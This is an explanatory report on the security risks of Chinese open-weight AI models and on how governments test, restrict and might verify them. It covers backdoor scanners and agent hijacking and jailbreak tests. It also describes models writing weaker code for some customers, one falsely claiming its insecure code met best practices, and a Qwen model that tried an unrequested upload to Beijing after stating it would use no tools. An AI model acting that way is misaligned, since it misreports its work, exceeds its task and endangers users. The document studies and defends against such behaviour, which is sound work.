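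In February 2026 Microsoft researchers made some progress on detecting backdoors in language models with *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner needs a model's weights, but the tester doesn't have to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies partly on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from what it can extract. It caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for most of the models with backdoors that made them write vulnerable code.

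If the scanner did as well on real products, a clean result would reduce a 10% probability of a backdoor to about 1.3%. But the 36 out of 41 backdoors it detected were fairly simple ones planted by researchers, and an intelligence service might use a quite different kind. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner's developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

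| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Access to the model | Misses a trigger that none of the questions contains |
| Weight analysis | The weights and similar models to compare | Weak on large models |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, a lot of computing and a behaviour to search for | Too many possible inputs in language models |
| Anthropic's detector | The model's internal activity as it answers | Tried on backdoors its own researchers had planted |
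| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Works best when the hidden output is always the same |

Only the first of these is open to a customer of a hosted service.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

None of the best-known public tests of Chinese models has found a planted backdoor, and most of these tests measured behaviour that anyone could observe. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

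One set of tests measured hijacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email) reads an attacker's message and follows its instructions instead of the user's. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those using leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

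CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These gaps are too large to be noise, but they are weak evidence of a backdoor. DeepSeek probably put less work into safety training than its American competitors. An attacker from any country can hijack such an agent, so the weakness gives China no special access. A ministry should still take the weakness seriously before connecting the model to its email. CAISI tested the American models in the same way, and gpt-oss is a useful comparison because its weights are public too. But the evaluation came from the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. DeepSeek is not publicly known to have replied.

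CAISI's third finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Other studies have had similar results. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures, and found framing in line with the Chinese state in 12.9% of answers from Chinese models and 4.0% of answers from others. The Chinese models' rate was 1.6 to 3.2 times that of the others, depending on which AI system graded the answers. It was also higher in Chinese (18.7%) than in English (7.1%).

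The AI company Interpretic asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. A grading model classified 98 of the answers as censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic was comparing the original model with a version it had modified to remove the censorship.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that American models, like Chinese ones, refuse more requests about China than about another country, real or fictional. They were also more cautious about requests that could help people organise, though this effect was about twice as large in Chinese models (27.1 percentage points, compared with 14.5 in American models).

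At least part of the political slant in Chinese models is clearly intentional. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid public AI services to generate, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The slant isn't a backdoor, because the rules are published and the effect is easy to measure. Testers know which subjects to ask about, whereas testers looking for a backdoor don't know what input would trigger it. A ministry can decide that the slant doesn't matter for translating invoices but rules the model out for writing briefings about Taiwan.

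### Code written for different customers

A more worrying possibility is that a model writes weaker software for some customers than for others, which isolating the model would not prevent.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when requests contained certain political terms. CrowdStrike's researchers gave 50 programming tasks to the downloadable version of the model and changed only the description of the customer or the setting. They used 121 descriptions and ran each request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. With no description, 19% of the answers contained a vulnerability. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare, an American website on law and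 security, adds that 16% of a Western open-weight model's answers were vulnerable without such wording, and that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

In one example, the task was to write a program that processes PayPal payments. When the prompt included the political wording, DeepSeek-R1 wrote passwords directly into the program, which also did not run properly. Its response still included the claim that the program followed PayPal's best practices.

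With 121 descriptions and only 250 requests for each, a few would look worse by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the politically sensitive ones stood out. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. It did not think DeepSeek had planted the effect. DeepSeek is not publicly known to have responded to this study either.

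In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compared the code they wrote for a US government agency with the code they wrote when nobody had named a customer. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher when writing for the agency. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 had scores 5% and 20% higher, but the published text does not make clear which score belongs to which model. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's was 18% lower.

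These percentages are based on less data than the report's title suggests. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016, mainly because the models refused most of the others. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, that would be fewer than eight results for each combination. With so few results, a rise of 5% could easily be chance, though one of 130% is hard to dismiss. Booz Allen reports no significance tests. It is also inconsistent about refusals, writing that Chinese models refused the China-related tasks in all cases, while the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%.

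The study's main strength is that Booz Allen tested an American model, Claude, in the same way. Claude's code evidently varied with the customer too, and was safer when written for the US government than for an unnamed user. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how well Claude writes code for the Chinese government. Booz Allen's list of customers included a Chinese government agency, but its charts show only the change for the American one.

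The report states that the models produced no backdoors and that there is no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Booz Allen sells security services to the US government and says it has invested in tools for testing foreign models, so it stands to gain from such a ban. The report includes no reply from the Chinese developers.

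The most careful of these tests appeared in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the phrase that named the customer. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store private text. Hirundo ran each finished program and attacked it with ready-made exploits, so it counted only flaws that an attacker could use.

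Attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, with 190 programs in each group. If the programs are independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 40 experiments. That would be fairly good evidence if this were the only comparison, but Hirundo compared several customers and looked at two kinds of flaw, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one such gap will appear by chance. An instruction to write secure code didn't close the gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer, with attacks succeeding against 74% of the programs for the contractor and 59% of those for the neutral customer.

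Hirundo also chose the task that had shown the clearest gap of the 11 in a small trial. The result therefore shows that Qwen3-Coder can behave this way, but gives little indication of how often it does so in ordinary work. Hirundo did not run the test on any American model. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication and no reply from Alibaba's Qwen team.

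| Study | Comparison | Result | Western models | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, Tibetan industrial system or no description | 27% and 19% of answers vulnerable | Two open-weight models | None known |
| Booz Allen | Five models, US agency or no customer | Qwen3-Coder +130%, three other Chinese models 0% to +20% | Claude, −18% | None in the report |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder, US or Chinese contractor | Attacks worked on 70% and 59% of programs | None | None found by 1 November |

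Hirundo, which sells this kind of repair, then retrained the model to remove its political slant, and the three main gaps were no longer significant. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, but there was already little doubt about that, since Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer between requests. The retraining is more useful as evidence that political training caused the gaps. However, it may also have changed how the model writes code in other ways, and in another comparison the retrained model still wrote weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

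The code results as a whole are most likely a side effect of training. The flaws are crude, such as missing logins and exposed passwords, and any attacker can exploit them. In Hirundo's test, 59% of the programs written for the Chinese contractor were also open to attack, so a Chinese spy would gain little from raising the American figure to 70%. Kimi's results also make a plan shared by the developers less likely, because it refused politically sensitive tasks but wrote no worse code for the US government. This evidence doesn't rule out intent, since Crypto AG's owners wanted the weaknesses in its machines to look like mistakes. Hirundo says its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

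To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give American and Chinese models of similar size the same tasks, chosen in advance, for customers from both countries. The closest study so far is *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), which varied the user's demographic background instead of nationality or employer. It found no systematic pattern in the security of code from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemini 2.5. Even so, a scanner found between 34 and 71 flaws in GPT-OSS-120B's code, depending on the user. Differences this large without any pattern are a good reason to distrust small gaps in the other studies.

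American models also often write insecure code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a test of four of them on 200 tasks. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that each task was designed to provoke. A security company paid for the study but says it did not influence the conclusions. A ministry that switches from Qwen to an American model therefore still has to check the code. People and software can inspect it whichever model wrote it.

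### An attempted upload to Beijing

The incident that looked most like spying also happened in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a routine security task, writing a rule to detect malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked the network settings and tried to upload a file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test system had no outside connection, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

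Cohere could not say whether this was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers interviewed by TechCrunch thought a leftover more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The details support them, since the file contained only a short test string and the same request produced a normal answer when Cohere tried it again. A model that practised tasks on Alibaba's computers during training could well have learned to send test files there. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October and that the model had been downloaded more than three million times.

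Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. At a rate of one in 100,000, the formula for sampling chips gives a ministry that ran 10,000 tests only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would have required about 300,000 tests. A service that handles ten million calls a week could still produce up to 100 such attempts each week. Blocking the model's outside connections, as Cohere had done, stops an upload whether or not tests have revealed it or anyone intended it.

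## What governments have decided about foreign AI models

No public test has shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a model. Many governments nevertheless restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its first worldwide success, before anyone had published a thorough test of it. Most worried about where users' questions went, which they could learn from the company's privacy policy.

A government can restrict the app on an official's phone, the hosted service, the open weights, or products that other companies build on those weights. DeepSeek's app and website send whatever the user types to servers in China, whereas a copy of the model isolated in a ministry's data centre sends nothing there.

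### The restrictions of 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

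The next day, Taiwan told its government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek. On 4 February, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove the company's products from their systems and devices. Its reasoning closely resembled that behind its 2018 decision on 5G: DeepSeek collected a lot of data, and a foreign government could order the company to hand it over.

South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers the same month because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's privacy regulator also got the company to suspend new downloads of its app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts, without users' consent, to a firm belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Downloads resumed at the end of April,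 after DeepSeek stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy. Huawei never had a similar opportunity, because no fix could change who was able to give it orders.

The Czech government banned state bodies from using DeepSeek in July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. The warning did not apply to DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them on its own machines without contact with the company's servers. India's finance ministry, by contrast, had told its staff in January not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers, because either could leak confidential documents. The ministry was evidently more concerned about data leaving its computers than about which country received them.

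American officials also restricted DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) found the pace remarkable and compared the officials' concerns with those behind the federal restrictions on Huawei. Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January, and a week later two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. In December 2025 Congress prohibited DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security purposes and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

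### The American removal order

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went much further in an order it published on 20 October 2026. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. No public information shows that any of them was using DeepSeek in its operational systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

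The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of officials from several agencies reviews suppliers and recommends action. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can do so for theirs. According to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), the first public order, in September 2025, removed the Swiss company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' systems. Such orders apply to agencies and their contractors but not to other companies, according to eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations.

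The law can also be applied to American suppliers. An appeals court relied on a broad reading of the law to uphold the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the military could use its models.

DHS issued the DeepSeek order months before announcing it. Bot Mutiny gives the printed release date as 24 July, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Secretary Markwayne Mullin's letter to 26 June. Agencies that need DeepSeek for a critical task have 60 days from when the order was issued to ask for an exception. If DHS counts from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared.

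Mullin's reasons mostly concern the app and the hosted service. The servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems, and the service collects personal data. Security researchers had also found critical flaws in the iPhone app. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to American models. Mullin's only claim about the models themselves is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

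The evidence against DeepSeek is good for its hosted service but thin for other products that use its models. An American contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends nothing to China, but the DHS order still covers its product. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says agencies will find such products hard to track.

The order may still be reasonable. If agencies were hardly using DeepSeek, they lose little by excluding it, and even a small chance of a backdoor can justify doing so. That argument gets weaker the more work and money it takes to find and replace third-party products.

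| Decision | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | App and hosted service | DeepSeek, for users in Italy | Inadequate answers about data |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Federal government bodies | Data collection and exposure to foreign orders |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025 | New downloads of the app | DeepSeek, for users in South Korea | Prompts sent to another company without consent |
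| Czech Republic, July 2025 | App and hosted service, but not isolated local models | State bodies | Data sent to China |
| US DHS, October 2026 | All DeepSeek products, and other companies' products built on them | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Chinese law, data collection, app flaws and possible malware |

China objected the day DHS published the order. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded that the US revoke it. Its spokesperson said China's Cybersecurity Law protects users' data, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). But the same law requires network operators to give technical support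 to the security services, which is the kind of access that worried DHS.

### The House report and the comparison with Huawei

The order left private companies free to use Chinese models. Two committees of the House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, had been investigating companies that put these models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with sensitive data, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026.

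The investigators took evidence from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue in the foreword that the US is repeating its mistake with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment kept spreading for years after the 2012 House report.

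The comparison with Huawei holds for price and speed of adoption. Rural phone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Airbnb's chief executive gave similar reasons in 2025 for using Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models have also spread quickly, reaching about two-fifths of downloads from Hugging Face. The comparison only partly holds for the late government response. Governments restricted DeepSeek on official devices within weeks of the app's success, but almost two years later the US still had no general rule for companies, and the October order did not create one.

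The main difference, according to the chairmen, is that Chinese models are harder to get rid of than Huawei's equipment was. Someone can find a radio on a mobile mast and take it down, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without naming the original.

An open-weight model is safer than a base station in one important way. Much of the worry about Huawei concerned future updates, but a downloaded model gets none unless its user installs them, and DeepSeek can't recall or disable a copy that runs offline. However, no government could recall the copies either if someone discovered a hidden behaviour in the weights.

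The chairmen also warn that companies may come to depend on models whose terms get worse. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In October, China proposed export restrictions on some of them, according to ABC News. This concern applies more to future models than to those companies have already installed. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a permissive licence that lets anyone keep using and changing it.

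Smalley reports a warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The evidence for this is weaker. A company that uses a model through a standard software interface can often switch to another fairly easily, though it would have to repeat any fine-tuning and testing. The chairmen say replacement can take months. Congress paid to remove Huawei equipment because it had ordered small phone companies to remove it and they could not afford to. It has given no such order to Airbnb or DoorDash.

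The report has a classified annex, like the 2012 House report on Huawei, so outsiders can't weigh everything the committees saw. The public finding on hidden behaviour is only that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Such differences exist, but so far they look more like side effects of training than sabotage.

Some of the report's most alarming material concerns a different danger, the use of AI models in cyberattacks. In September and October 2026 someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. These are good reasons to worry about what criminals can do with powerful open-weight models, but they are not evidence that such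 a model would harm the company that runs it. A purchasing ban also would not take the model away from criminals.

### Accusations of copying

The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Bot Mutiny. Beijing has dismissed such claims.

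If the accusation is true, the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and saved a lot of expensive research. The accusation is little evidence of whether their models contain backdoors, because a developer can copy a model without adding a backdoor or add one to a model it built itself. But it does bear on the companies' honesty, so a buyer might reasonably trust their assurances less.

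American documents often discuss model copying and security risks together. A House committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek accused the company of spying and said it had highly likely used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. DHS also cited a House select committee report in its order, but the risks it listed concern data and security, not copying. Knowing whose answers trained a model does little to help an agency decide whether its data are safe.

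### Why a country label can miss the source

Rules about "Chinese models" usually depend on who published a model, but a model published in one country may be built from an earlier model from another. Cisco's 2026 work on model lineage concerns this ancestry.

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Most of the model's knowledge still came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also published a model based on an American one. It made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning a model from the American company Meta on answers that R1 had generated.

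Companies don't always disclose which model they built theirs on. When Anysphere released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anysphere confirmed this after a user noticed Kimi's name in a model identifier. A government customer who had asked only where Anysphere was based would not have learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

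Inspectors can compare two models' weights for signs that one was built from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its original than to an unrelated model. The token vocabulary and layer arrangement give further clues. The comparison requires both sets of weights, so a customer of a hosted service can't make it without the operator's help.

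It also works poorly for distillation, because a developer can train a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights. Some traits can still pass between the two. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights, and mostly failed when they had not, which suggests that shared ancestry can affect which traits a model picks up as well as how it should be labelled.

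DHS's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers a Meta model that someone fine-tuned on a few thousand of DeepSeek's answers, so agencies will have to decide how far back in a model's lineage to look.

### Alternatives to a ban

A proposal on Just Security, an American law and national security website, recommends the sequence "test, standardize, restrict". Restrictions would then depend on test results measured against a common standard, which would give developers a reason to fix their models. South Korea's privacy regulator did something similar with the DeepSeek app. However, hidden triggers are not as easy to detect as data transfers. A model that passed the tests would be suitable for more uses than an untested one, but passing would not be enough to clear it for a weapons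 system.

Testing also has to keep up with new releases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has called for rapid official assessments of Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its results on DeepSeek's R1-0528 four months after the model came out, so a company choosing a model in the meantime would have had to decide without them. DeepSeek had released another new version the day before the results were published.

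Official assessments would help small buyers most, since they can't run thousands of tests themselves. A bill in Congress would take a similar approach, promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Warnings would be more persuasive abroad if the same office published equally frank results for American models.

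The House committees first recommend building an American alternative to Chinese models and finding out which models companies are running. The committees found that the US has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Two senior House Republicans have urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A good, cheap American model would reduce the use of Chinese models without a government order, even in countries where Washington can't issue one.

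A company can reject a foreign AI app and still use the model's weights, as Microsoft did in 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that staff were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of the data going to China and the risk of propaganda. Microsoft was meanwhile offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud, after testing and modifying it. This kept customers' questions with Microsoft, but customers still bore the risk of anything the tests had missed.

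Supporters of open weights can also point out that independent researchers were able to test Chinese models so closely because they could download them. A ban on the weights would make this research harder if it covered laboratories as well as offices. Experts quoted in Chinese state media add that restrictions could raise costs and hurt innovation without stopping the models' spread (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). These experts have an interest in saying so, but the download figures support their claim about the models' spread.

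The Czech rule seems to fit the public evidence best. It stops the known transfer of data to China and leaves agencies free to judge locally run models task by task. An agency could let an isolated Chinese model sort old documents but bar it from writing software for a power station, where one missed flaw could do great damage. This requires staff who can keep the model isolated and check its work. A government without such staff may prefer a broad ban because it is easier to enforce.

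### How China limits American models

China controls foreign models mainly through its rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider building on someone else's model should use one that the authorities have registered. This applies to open-weight models too, so a Chinese company can't simply build a public chatbot on Meta's Llama.

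No American model is publicly known to have got through this process. Apple turned to Alibaba instead of its American partner, OpenAI, for AI features on iPhones in China. American developers also keep their services out of the country. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

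The Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what the public reads. Unlike the accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip, they don't rest on a claim of backdoors. They also allow research and internal use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an army academy, had adapted a version of Llama for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its licence, but it had no way to take the weights back.

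### Europe's fear of being cut off

European governments depend on American companies for most of their cloud computing and for many of the best AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Europeans worry about American access to their data and also worry that the US government could order a company to stop serving them.

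In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the US had sanctioned, had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had ever cut off its services to the court. The following month, a French Senate committee asked a Microsoft executive under oath whether the company could guarantee that it would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. The executive said it could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

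In February 2026 the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on members' work devices because its technicians could not guarantee the safety of data sent to outside servers. The French armed forces signed an agreement with Mistral, a French developer, to use its models on infrastructure that France controls. They therefore don't have to rely on a foreign developer or cloud for these models, but Mistral still trains them on Nvidia's chips.

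The two worries can lead a European ministry to opposite choices. A hosted American model may be better and safer to use, but its operator can withdraw it overnight. A Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's own computers avoids that risk, but may contain something that no test has found. American and European open-weight models also avoid the risk of withdrawal, provided the ministry doesn't run them on an American cloud. Continuity of service therefore depends more on who runs the model than on which country it came from.

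## Verifying an AI agreement on hardware that rival states do not trust

A government can refuse to buy foreign chips or models it does not trust, but rivals that agree to limit AI must each check what the other is doing on the other's own machines. If the United States and China agreed that neither would train a very powerful model without passing certain safety tests, each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres, but would have little reason to trust data from the chips there.

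A monitoring device could supply that evidence, but each side would distrust it, especially if the other had built it. Chinese officials would fear that a device reporting to Washington also copied their models' weights or could sabotage the data centre. American officials would fear that Chinese engineers had altered the device to report harmless work whatever the chips were doing.

### How arms control handled the same problem

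Nuclear inspectors faced this problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, a rough measurement was enough, and it revealed little about the warheads' design.

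Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder, because a radiation measurement good enough to prove it also reveals how the warhead is built. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed box that takes the detailed measurement but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the box leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that the light shows the true result.

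Britain and Norway began working on such a box together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not allowed to help it get them, so Britain had real secrets to protect from its partner. Engineers from both countries designed the device together, so neither country had to accept a finished box from the other. In 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead in Norway. The Norwegians played the nuclear state, the British played the inspectors, and a cobalt source stood in for plutonium. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010.

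Joint design does not show that the finished device matches the design. Arms-control researchers therefore suggest building several identical devices and choosing among them at random. If one of ten devices is used to measure a warhead and the other nine go to laboratories, a single altered device has a 90% chance of going to a laboratory. As with sampled chips, random selection doesn't help if someone has altered all ten in a way the laboratories can't recognise. The host also tends to keep the device that measured the warhead, in case it has stored secrets, so the inspectors may never examine the device whose result they relied on.

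After three decades of research, nobody has built electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty trust, except for extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. No arms-control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm warheads. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built such a barrier around a processor from 1975, partly because its designers could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later.

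An AI agreement would also be harder to check than a nuclear one, because any trained expert can measure the radiation from plutonium, but no instrument can measure whether a model is dangerous. A chip gives off much the same heat whether its work is allowed or banned.

### What inspectors would have to check

The most detailed public study of the problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of them at the American research organisation RAND. They consider only work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months, and divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

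- confirm that declared work was done as described
- confirm that this work follows the rules
- confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will choose the hidden data centre, and better monitoring of known data centres would not raise the 20% chance of catching it.

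Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks without the others.

| Layer | What the inspected state has to trust | What the inspecting state has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions inside the AI chips, which sign records of their work | The records reveal only what was agreed | The chips' designer and factory, and the secret keys in the chips |
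| Taps that copy data passing between chips | The taps do not leak what they copy | Nobody has altered or bypassed the taps |
| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | The sensors cannot spy or sabotage | The readings are genuine and precise enough |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff will not reveal unrelated secrets | Staff know about violations and dare to report them |
| Interviews with staff | Questions stay within agreed limits | Staff cannot all lie convincingly |
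| National intelligence | Nothing, since it needs no consent | Its own agencies |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need little new technology. They also benefit from the size of AI projects, because any contributor might notice something odd, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. However, a state could confine a violation to a small group that it watches closely, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be involved as AI takes over more of the work.

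They are much less confident about the technical layers. A determined state could probably bypass these until researchers solve a long list of problems. The security functions in today's AI chips have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Academic researchers have also published physical attacks that extract secrets from the protected areas of modern processors. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

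Separate taps and sensors avoid that expense because technicians can add them to existing chips. But precise results might require one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would also need access to connections that chip makers keep secret or build into the same package as the chip.

To make such devices acceptable, Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure similar to the British-Norwegian one. Both states would use the same simple, published design. The inspected state would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they can transmit. The inspecting state would use suppliers it trusts, seal the devices and return to check some of the seals.

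### Re-running work in a data centre that both sides guard

An inspector who can't trust the chips can check their results by repeating some of the computations elsewhere. The MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could show that a data centre has not secretly trained a large model.

The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do and, during training, saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the declared work at random. For each stretch, they start with the model saved at the beginning, repeat the training steps on other computers and check whether they get the model saved at the end. If the register proves accurate, they add up the declared work and check whether the chips had enough time left for a violation.

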